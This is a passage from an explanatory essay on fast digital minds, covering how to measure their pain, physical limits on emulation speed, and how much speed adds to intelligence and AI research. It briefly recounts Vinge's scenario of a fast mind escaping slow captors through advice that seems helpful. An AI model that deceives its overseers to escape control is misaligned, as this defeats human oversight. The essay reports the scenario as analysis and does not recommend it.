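He thinks that if felt duration is the pace of thought relative to outside events, a faster mind doesn't have more pleasure and pain per hour. Having more thoughts per minute during a toothache doesn't in itself make the toothache worse. It might do so indirectly, for instance by drawing more attention to the pain, but then the toothache is worse because the pain is more intense.

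This seems right about a falling climber whose thoughts race while the rest of her brain runs normally. But when an emulated person is sped up, the processes that produce her pain speed up along with her thoughts. *The Subject in Subjective Time* makes a related objection, that people who imagine thinking faster picture their thoughts racing but don't picture the part of them that perceives speeding up. If that part speeds up too, the world seems to slow down. The thesis also points out that we usually measure brain activity by counting events. A brain running twice as fast fires twice as many spikes per hour, and it would be odd if experience were the one thing that didn't increase. But this assumes that experience adds up over time as spikes do. It could instead be like temperature, which doesn't rise the longer a room stays at 20 degrees.

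In work on animals, Schukraft defends subjective time by analogy with intensity. An electric shock matters because of how much it hurts, not how many volts it delivers, so perhaps a pain's length should also be judged by how it feels. Mogensen answers that the voltage is analogous to how long your hand touched the stove. The burning sensation afterwards is what matters, and we can time it with a clock.

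One theory holds that experience comes in frames and that an event feels longer when it contains more of them. Mogensen objects to counting each frame of pain as one unit of badness, because a mind with continuous experience seems possible. If we treated such a mind's experience between waking and falling asleep as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

A higher frame rate might still make pain worse by letting the subject feel sharper peaks. Suppose the badness of a pain equals the square of its intensity, and a pain alternates rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8. Its average badness is 34 for a mind that feels the changes and 25 for one that blurs them into a constant 5. But nobody knows whether slower minds blur pain like this, and a higher frame rate would not make a steady pain worse.

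### A ceiling on what extra frames could add

Mogensen finds one explanation that would cover steady pains too. Perhaps people are conscious only in short bursts, with gaps that they never notice. If each burst, or percept, lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, pain fills this share of the time:

x / (x + y)

If percepts came more often and each still lasted x, they would fill more of the gaps, and there would be more pain in an hour. Once the gaps are gone, no more percepts fit in. The most that a higher frame rate could multiply the pain by is therefore:

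(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x

The ceiling is 2 if percepts and gaps each last 50 milliseconds, and 10 if percepts last 10 milliseconds and gaps last 90. For an hour of pain to be a thousand times worse in a fast mind, the gaps would have to be 999 times as long as the percepts. Ordinary people would then be conscious for less than a minute of a 16-hour waking day.

Uniform rescaling stays far below this ceiling because it shortens the percepts as well as the gaps. At k = 1,000, percepts of 10 milliseconds shrink to 10 microseconds, the gaps shrink in proportion, and pain fills the same tenth of the hour as before. On this explanation, an emulated person therefore has no extra pain. Mogensen adds that even where the explanation works, it implies that clock time matters, since the pain is worse only because it fills more of the hour.

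*The Subject in Subjective Time* reports Michael St. Jules's point that the ceiling disappears if percepts are instantaneous. Any number of them could then fit into an hour, and it would make sense to count them, since adding up their durations would give zero for every pain. Mogensen called the objection interesting and said he would have to think more about it. The thesis describes instantaneous percepts as unlikely.

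### What each side has to accept

If clock time determines the amount of pleasure and pain, a subjective hour of simulated agony counts for a thousandth as much when it runs a thousand times faster. But the subject still goes through every moment of it, begs for it to stop at the same points, and remembers an hour. On this measure, torturing a simulated person would be almost harmless on a fast enough computer, and slowing a happy mind down a thousandfold would give it a thousand times as much happiness without adding any pleasant thoughts.

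The thesis illustrates the same difficulty with an arcade game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a player lives an entire human life in a few minutes. Measured by the clock, that life contains only a few minutes' worth of joy and grief. The intuition that this is absurd is a little suspect, because a player who woke up with false memories of a whole life would feel just as strongly about it. The choice between agonies is harder to explain away. The clock-time view favors half a second of agony that feels like a million years over one ordinary second of agony, and the thesis describes an inability to accept that trade.

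If we measure pleasure and pain in subjective time, their clock duration doesn't matter. Suppose a computer spreads one second of someone's agony over a thousand years. A rescuer who switches it off after 500 years spares the subject only half a second. If a hospital treats an ordinary patient and an emulated one running at k = 1,000, each minute of delay would mean nearly 17 hours of pain for the emulated patient. At a million times human speed, one suffering mind would count as much as a million human patients in equal pain, more than a hospital could hold.

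In 2023 Mogensen gave some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally, and that longer pains are usually worse because of a deeper property that has nothing essentially to do with time. This property might be the same in every replay of Simone's life, but he does not say what it could be.

In his informal summary, Mogensen puts the probability of morally relevant differences in the rate of experience between animal species at 10 to 30 percent, well below the figure he attributes to Schukraft. He concludes that fast digital minds should also get significantly less weight. But at high speeds, even a small probability greatly increases the expected weight. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that subjective time is the right measure, and a 90 percent chance that clock time is, would on average count an hour of pain at k = 1,000 as about 101 ordinary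 hours.

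## Physical limits on how fast a mind could run

If subjective time is the right measure of pleasure and pain, how much a fast mind's pleasure and pain matter depends on how fast it can run. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think thousands of times faster than people. Today, a simulated network with as many neurons as a human brain runs dozens of times slower than the brain.

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, based on scans of one team member's brain. The simulation ran on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of model time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons averaged 7 spikes a second, and 119 seconds when they averaged 30. The network left out signal delays and learning, and its cortical neurons had about 1,000 synapses each, while human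 neurons can have 10,000.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) raised the number of synapses to 100 trillion on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They report that the simulation sustained 24 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, but do not say how its speed compares with a brain's.

Small models run much faster. The standard test is the model of a square millimetre of cortex that Schmidt adapted for BrainScaleS-1. In 2019, a digital neuromorphic machine ran the full version at biological speed, and by 2023 a cluster of reprogrammable chips had run it 20 times faster than that. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues set the current record of 22.7 times biological speed on four Graphcore machine-learning chips, in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026). Neuroscientists would like to reach 100 times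 biological speed, because learning takes hours or days of model time.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Speed relative to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale network on graphics processors | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1/65 to 1/119 |
| Patch of cortex on four Graphcore chips | 77,169 | 300 million | 22.7 |
| Reduced patch of cortex on BrainScaleS-1 | 7,712 | 2.4 million | 10,000 |

### Why large simulations are slow

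More processors do not always make a simulation faster. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight chips instead of four, the speed fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time. Their simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of model time, so at the record speed of 22.7 times real time, each step takes 4.4 microseconds. Delivering the spikes takes up the most of that time, because their targets are scattered through memory, and updating the neurons takes up the least. The processors also wait for one another at each step, so the busiest one determines how long the step takes.

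The same problem is worse in a model of a whole brain. Feng and colleagues ran their simulation on part of a machine called LineShine. Going by the machine's specifications, that part could in theory perform 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, but the simulation achieved about 1 percent of that. The messages carrying spikes averaged 357 bytes, and the network reaches full capacity only with messages of several thousand bytes. A brain avoids this traffic because each connection has its own fibre.

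Memory is the other bottleneck. Feng and colleagues saved most of it by not storing the synapses. Each time a neuron fires, a random number generator recreates its synapses from the same seed, so they always come out the same. This works because the model draws its connections at random and never changes them, so it would not work for a copy of a particular person's brain or for any brain that learns. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also identifies memory and the links between processors, not raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

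### Light and the size of the machine

Better engineering could speed up the traffic between processors, but no signal can travel faster than light. Suppose a spike takes a time d to cross the brain. In a uniformly sped-up machine it has to cross in d/k, so the machine can be no wider than:

L = c · d / k

Here c is the speed of light. For a delay of 10 milliseconds, L is 3 kilometres at k = 1,000 and 3 metres at k = 1,000,000. Signals in cables travel more slowly than c, so a real machine would have to be narrower still.

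Neurons with shorter delays between them have to be closer together. The shortest delay in the cortical model is 0.1 milliseconds, which becomes 0.1 nanoseconds at k = 1,000,000, and light travels only 3 centimetres in that time. Brains already place most connected neurons near one another, so a machine with the same layout and size as a brain could meet all these requirements at once. The fastest axons conduct spikes at about 100 metres per second and light is 3 million times faster, so such a machine could reach a k of about 3 million.

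Current networks reach their limit at a much lower k. A signal takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop in LineShine's network, so even if nothing else took any time, a 10-millisecond delay could be sped up by a factor of at most about 9,300, and a 0.1-millisecond delay by at most about 93.

### How much computation a brain needs

The other limits depend on how much computing an emulation requires. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications) per second it would take to emulate a brain in real time at different levels of detail. A model of 100 million groups of neurons would need 10¹⁵, a network of individual spiking neurons 10¹⁸, and a model of the electrical activity in each part of each neuron 10²². Adding the cells' chemistry raises the figure to 10²⁵, and tracking individual molecules raises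 it to 10⁴³.

Nobody knows which level a mind needs. In a later model at the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg assumed the electrical level, give or take one level, following the consensus at an expert workshop. Zanichelli and colleagues think that running a biophysically detailed human-scale model in real time would need an exascale computer, which performs at least 10¹⁸ operations per second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a much lower estimate, that 10¹⁵ operations per second exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. That estimate comes from comparing AI programs with brain regions that do similar tasks, so it suggests how much computing is needed to match what a brain does, which may be much less than is needed to copy how the brain does it.

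### Heat

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = k_B · T · ln 2

Information erased from a computer's memory ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each floating-point operation erases 1,000 bits, a spiking network the size of a brain would release at least 3 watts when run in real time, less than the brain's 20. Current machines are far less efficient. Schöfmann and colleagues measured 13 nanojoules per synaptic event, enough to erase more than four trillion bits at Landauer's minimum.

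Speed makes heat harder to remove for two reasons. The power rises in proportion to k, and light forces the machine to shrink, which leaves less surface for the heat to escape through. For a spherical machine as wide as light allows, the heat passing through each square metre of surface is:

k³ · P₁ / (π · c² · d²)

P₁ is the power at biological speed. Doubling the speed means removing eight times as much heat per square metre. The table gives the highest k for a 10-millisecond delay if the surface can shed a megawatt per square metre, about the limit for water cooling a hot chip. The last row is for the earlier example of a machine with a human brain's synapses and BrainScaleS-1's energy use.

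| Level of detail | Power at biological speed | Highest k | Width of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 3 milliwatts | 21 million | 14 centimetres |
| Spiking neurons | 3 watts | 2.1 million | 1.4 metres |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 29 kilowatts | 100,000 | 30 metres |
| Cell chemistry | 29 megawatts | 10,000 | 300 metres |
| Spiking neurons, at today's energy use | 1.8 megawatts | 25,000 | 120 metres |

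Pumping coolant through the interior might remove a hundred times more heat, but k grows as the cube root of the heat removed, so it would rise only 4.6 times. The machine in the last row would already draw 45 gigawatts, nearly as much electricity as France uses on average.

The first four rows are optimistic because Landauer's minimum applies only to infinitely slow erasure. Erasing a bit in a finite time takes extra energy, roughly in inverse proportion to the time taken. Making each component erase k times faster therefore multiplies the extra energy per bit by k and the extra power by k². Using k times as many components at the old speed keeps the extra energy per bit the same, but the speed of light limits the size of the machine they must fit into.

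### Computing without erasing

Flipping a bit erases no information, because flipping it again restores it. An AND operation, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, does lose information, since an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can avoid such losses. One way is to use an operation that has three inputs and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which are unchanged.

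This reversible computing gets around Landauer's minimum, and engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. But they save energy by working slowly. Charging a capacitor suddenly turns ½ · C · V² into heat. Charging it gradually through a resistance R, over a time t much longer than R · C, wastes only about:

(R · C / t) · C · V²

Halving the time a reversible circuit takes for each operation doubles the energy wasted per operation, so running the same circuit k times faster multiplies its power by k². Spreading the work over more circuits would let each run more slowly, but the volume available to them shrinks as 1/k³. If reversible circuits fill the machine, the heat per square metre rises as k⁷, so a tenfold speedup requires ten million times as much cooling per square metre. Reversible computing could therefore greatly reduce the power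 needed to run a moderately fast mind, but it would do little to raise the maximum speed.

A reversible computer also accumulates records of its intermediate steps. Bennett's method clears them by copying the result and then running the steps backwards. A reversible emulation would therefore go through many of its states twice, once in reverse. Functionalists would have to decide whether a toothache still hurts when the emulation runs backwards, since each state then causes the one that originally came before it. If it does, a reversible machine might double the pain, though the subject would never remember more than one toothache.

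### Energy and quantum mechanics

Even a machine that wasted no energy would have a maximum speed. In quantum mechanics, a system changes because the parts of its state that have different energies oscillate at different frequencies, and with little energy available the system cannot change quickly. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least this long to reach a completely distinct state:

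t = h / 4E

A system that passes through a long series of distinct states needs at least h/2E for each step, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its ground state. It can therefore take at most about 3 × 10³³ steps per second for each joule.

Neurons are nowhere near the quantum limit on how fast a system with a given energy can change state. Raising a 200-picofarad membrane by 15 millivolts stores about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which would allow a change of state in under 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A spike takes a millisecond, more than 10¹⁷ times as long.

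In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its mass were available as energy. Splitting the work among many processors would not raise this limit, because each would get less energy and run more slowly. The machine would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd writes that its memory "looks like a thermonuclear explosion". Removing its errors alone could take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers the 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel machines and a billion for serial ones.

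Taken alone, 10⁴⁰ operations per second would allow a spiking brain model to run 10¹⁹ times faster than biology, again assuming 1,000 elementary operations per floating-point operation. At that speed, a 10-millisecond delay would shrink to 10⁻²¹ seconds, in which light crosses less than a hundredth of the width of an atom. Heat and the speed of light would limit the speedup long before energy did.

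The speed of a mind run on Lloyd's laptop would be limited by signal travel time rather than by how fast bits can flip. A bit in it could flip 10 billion times while a signal crossed the machine. A signal crosses a brain in about the time of ten spikes, and uniform rescaling has to preserve this ratio of crossing time to spike time. At 10 centimetres across, the laptop could therefore run a brain at most about 30 million times faster than biology. Its remaining capacity could run more minds or more detailed ones.

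### What the limits rule out

The energy limit does rule out running the most detailed emulations at high speed. A model that tracked individual molecules would need about 10⁴⁶ elementary operations per second, so a kilogram of ordinary matter would run it a million times slower than the brain it copied. If a mind depended on that much detail, speeding it up would require a physical copy that used real molecules instead of simulating them, and molecules can't easily be made to react faster.

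The larger a mind is, the more the speed of light limits how fast it can run. A data centre 100 metres across could not run a uniformly sped-up brain at more than about 30,000 times biological speed if the brain's parts had to exchange signals across the whole building. A mind with parts on opposite sides of the Earth would have to run at less than a quarter of biological speed, even if its signals could pass straight through the planet.

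These limits don't help decide whether a fast system has a mind. An emulator running at k = 1,000 is within the limits of light and heat at every level down to cell chemistry, and the three views still differ on whether it has a mind. The limits also don't provide the fixed duration T that the third view needs. The minimum time in quantum mechanics depends on the available energy, and the minimum time for a signal depends on the size of the machine, so neither is the same for all minds.

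A designer could exceed the light limit by speeding up each part of the machine and accepting that signals between distant parts arrive late, but this would no longer be uniform rescaling. At ten times the limit, 100 milliseconds of model time, instead of 10, would pass in each half of the machine before a signal arrived from the other. Different neurons would fire, so even functionalists would not expect the same mental states. If Hofstadter is right that slow communication helps to keep two people separate, increasing the speed further might gradually turn one mind into two.

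## What speed alone adds to intelligence

The limits set by the speed of light and heat dissipation allow a mind to run thousands of times faster than a human brain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster, a speed superintelligence. Katja Grace contrasts it with his other two kinds in *Superintelligence 5*, her notes for a reading group on the book. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together, as in a company or a scientific field. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do work that no other animal can.

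Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is a whole-brain emulation on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes the passage. At k = 10,000, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At k = 1,000,000, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures come only from multiplying the elapsed time by k, so four hours at k = 10,000 are about four and a half years of model time.

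Even at k = 1,000, a year of model time takes 8 hours and 46 minutes. If a company announced a new product at nine in the morning, an emulated rival no cleverer than a good human engineer could spend a year of model time studying it, designing a better one and writing the plans, and finish before six that evening.

A thousand ordinary engineers would supply as many hours of thought in a day as one engineer running a thousand times faster, but they could not always use them. Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, which someone running ten times faster would find ten times sooner, while ten people searching would find it only a little sooner. A long proof is even harder to divide, because each step depends on the ones before it and most of the thousand would have nothing to do. Grace concludes that a comparable fast mind could do at least as well as a group at any task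 a group can do. Groups bring a variety of knowledge and approaches, but she thinks a single fast system could also try different approaches one after another.

Forecasts about AI often combine faster thinking with more copies. In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg, argued that superintelligence could arrive even if no single AI system ever surpassed human level, as long as computing power kept growing. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes their scenario. A thousand copies of an AI multiply tenfold each year, reaching 100 million after five years, and each thinks a hundred times faster than a person. Together they would do as much thinking as ten billion people, more than the Earth's population.

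### A dog at high speed

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that speed alone could make a mind dangerous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. He argues that within a few of the prisoner's years, the prisoner could come up with advice that the captors found helpful and that also set the prisoner free.

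Vinge called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock only "weak superhumanity". He thought strong superhumanity would be something more, though he found it hard to say what. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

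The similarity proof implies that a dog uniformly sped up by k = 1,000, in a world sped up by the same factor, knows after one year what an ordinary dog would know if it lived for a thousand years. Speed only lets a mind reach sooner what it would eventually have reached.

Some problems may be beyond a human mind at any speed, as others are beyond a dog's. But people went from stone tools to calculus with much the same brains, because they wrote things down, taught each other and built on the results. A fast human mind could do this too, and it could also work on designing better minds, which a fast dog could not. Grace reports Bostrom's view that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so they differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can ultimately achieve.

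A single emulated person might not get far on speed alone. Uniform rescaling speeds up forgetting and ageing along with thought, so an 80-year life at k = 1,000 would end after 29 days. Gwern Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* counts freedom from ageing among the advantages of an emulation, which could earn a dozen doctorates without using up its best decades. An emulation has that advantage only if its designer leaves ageing out of the model, a departure from uniform rescaling that most people would welcome. Vinge expected his fast prisoner to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks of outside time would be more than 57,000 subjective years.

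### Waiting for everything else

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, raised a different objection, which Grace reports in *Superintelligence 6*. He argues that faster thought cannot speed up progress very much, because progress soon has to wait for slower processes. Computer engineers use a formula for this, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and thinking takes up a share p of it. If thinking becomes k times faster and everything else stays the same, the project takes (1 − p) + p/k. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new one:

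S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If 90 percent of a project is thinking and thinking speeds up by a factor k of 1,000, the new time is 0.1 + 0.0009 of the original, so the overall speedup S is 9.9. Raising k to a million brings S only to about 10, because the tenth of the project that is not thinking still takes as long as before. Halving the time that tenth takes, with k still at 1,000, would bring S to almost 20. Once thinking is fast, shortening the rest of the project helps much more than speeding up thinking further.

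The table applies the formula to three projects that would each take an ordinary person 2,000 working hours. The split between thinking and waiting is invented, but the order of the projects is realistic.

| | Proving a theorem | Writing software | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of thinking | 1,990 | 1,600 | 600 |
| Hours of waiting | 10 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Thinking share p | 0.995 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
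| Total hours at k = 1,000 | 12 | 402 | 1,401 |
| Speedup S | 167 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Waiting in model time | 1.1 years | 46 years | 160 years |

Mathematics gains the most because a mathematician needs little besides time to think. But computers would seem slow to a mathematician sped up a thousandfold. A processor running at three billion cycles per second would complete only three million in each second the mathematician experienced, about as many as a home computer of the early 1980s. Other people would still need months to read a proof and find its mistakes.

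Programmers have to run software to find out whether it works. At k = 1,000, a test that takes one minute by the clock keeps a programmer waiting for nearly 17 subjective hours. Branwen discusses a similar case, a chamber in the anime series *Dragon Ball Z* where a year passes inside for every day outside. If Google sent its Android programmers there, they would come back the next day with a year's worth of changes. Google would then have to review the changes, test them under real conditions and send them to customers, all at ordinary speed.

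In biology, how fast cells grow limits how fast research can go. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, however fast the researcher thinks. Branwen points out that someone in the chamber could read any number of papers about rats but would have trouble keeping rats, and could not run a drug trial on patients outside.

### Working around the waits

Branwen finds surprisingly few uses for the chamber but thinks a speedup would be more useful to emulated minds. People in the chamber are cut off from the outside world for a year, whereas an emulation could send out a question and do something else until the answer came, or slow itself down if it had nothing else to do.

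Switching between projects raises total output but doesn't shorten any one project. The fast biologist in the table would finish a project's 600 hours of thinking in 36 minutes. While the cells for that project grew, it could do the thinking for more than 2,300 others. But it would need 2,300 laboratories, and each project would still take 58 days. Switching also doesn't help when each project can't be planned until the previous one has produced results.

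A fast mind could also redesign the experiments so that it waits less. Suppose the biologist knows that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain kind of cell, and each test takes 140 hours. The biologist could put half the compounds into one dish, see whether the cells die, and keep halving the group that contains the lethal compound. That takes ten rounds, or 1,400 hours. A faster method is to number the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and prepare ten dishes at once. The first dish gets every compound whose first digit is 1, the second gets every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. After one round, the dishes in which the cells died show which digits of the lethal compound's number are 1, provided that the compounds don't interfere with one another.

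This trick would cut an ordinary biologist's project from 2,000 hours to 740 and the fast biologist's from 1,401 to 141. Careful planning helps a fast mind more because thinking takes it almost no time, so it spends nearly the whole project waiting. A mind with years to spare between experiments would find many such tricks and could replace some experiments with calculation. But it could not shorten every experiment, since a trial to test whether five years of a drug prevents heart disease takes five years.

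Amdahl's law can also favour fast minds. Suppose that specialised software does nine tenths of a project almost instantly and a person does the rest. The person's share then takes nearly all the time, so replacing the person with a mind at k = 1,000 would make the whole project almost a thousand times faster. Branwen argues from this that better tools would increase the economic pressure to remove slow humans from the work.

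Fast thought may also use up the easy discoveries. In the discussion below Grace's notes, Phil Goetz estimates that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. He blames organisation, since researchers can read only a tiny part of what others publish. A mind that reads a thousand times faster would largely escape that problem. Another reader, who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thinks the remaining problems get harder. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple, but within years a publishable result required a clean stack of several different layers with wires in exactly the right places. If this reader is right, a fast mind would reach the hard problems sooner and then slow down like everyone else, especially where they need more laboratory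 work.

### What fast AI systems get done

Language models already produce text much faster than people. Their tokens average about three quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives an average output per task, on a set of difficult tests, of 27,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 62,000 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A person speaking 150 words a minute would need two and a quarter hours to say the first aloud and more than five hours to say the second. At 100 tokens a second, an ordinary rate for commercial models in 2025, a model would produce the first in four and a half minutes and the second in about ten, 30 times faster than the speaker.

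The two models both scored 53, although one wrote more than twice as much as the other, so writing speed is a poor measure of how fast a model thinks. An older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 30 on the same index. Running it faster would produce the same answers sooner and leave its score at 30, much as Vinge expected that speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human insight.

Extra speed can still improve a model's answers if the model uses it to do more work before answering. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, seem to be the cause. Speed makes these long workings more practical, because a user who would not wait two hours for an answer may well wait five minutes.

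Language models are not sped-up copies of a brain or any other slower system, so they have no acceleration factor, and their abilities are no evidence about whether a mind survives uniform rescaling. A model can write 30 times faster than a person speaks and still fail at a job the person finishes in a morning. Amdahl's law applies to any kind of fast worker, however, and AI companies now have fast workers in projects that otherwise move slowly.

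OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how much coding agents, language models that carry out tasks on a computer, contribute to the company's own research. Agents finished 46 percent of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Suppose such tasks made up all of a researcher's work, and agents finished their 46 percent instantly while people did the rest at the usual pace. By Amdahl's law, the research would go at most 1.9 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because people have to check the results and they probably delegate the tasks that suit agents best, or larger, because agents can take on work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

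Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, in which a new model learns from data, but failed at 75 percent of the harder coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Success at monitoring speeds up research less than it might seem to, because a training run that needs three weeks of computing takes three weeks however quickly the agent watching it can read.

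In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that some components of its AI research were becoming automated, with humans still involved, but that the research had not accelerated significantly from end to end. Amdahl's law predicts this when the automated parts are a small share of the total time. The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview is weaker evidence than an assessment, but both accounts could be right. They may describe different months, and a factor can be major to the people who work with it without speeding up the whole process much.

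Evidence from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, suggests a larger effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of the company by her colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company said it might be about to meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Under Amdahl's law, even an extremely fast AI can double the rate of progress only if it speeds up tasks that used to take at least half of the total time. If that share stayed at half, no further increase in the AI's speed would get the company past a factor of two. Cotra notes that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, but for the acceleration to compound, AI would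 have to keep taking over more of the remaining work.

### What requires a mind and what requires only ability

Neither Amdahl's law nor Bostrom's definition refers to experience. An emulated engineer who designs a year's worth of products by six in the evening is a speed superintelligence whether or not the engineer experiences anything. Someone who thinks that a mind needs particular physical rates can therefore accept every number in the table of projects. The similarity proof covers spikes, and spikes control what the emulation writes. A theorem is just as useful if its author felt nothing, and Vinge's prisoner could escape the house without feeling confined in it.

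The claim that the engineer lives through a year in under nine hours is much stronger, because it requires that the engineer has a mind and that the length of its experience follows something like the pace of its thought.

The 160-year wait in the table for cells to grow would only leave hardware idle if the system had no mind, but a mind whose experience follows its pace of thought could experience it as a far longer confinement than any human has endured. Branwen compares even one year in the chamber to a maximum-security prison. If the emulation has nothing else to do, its operators could run it at human speed until the cells are ready. The project would finish at the same time, and the mind would experience a wait of 58 days.
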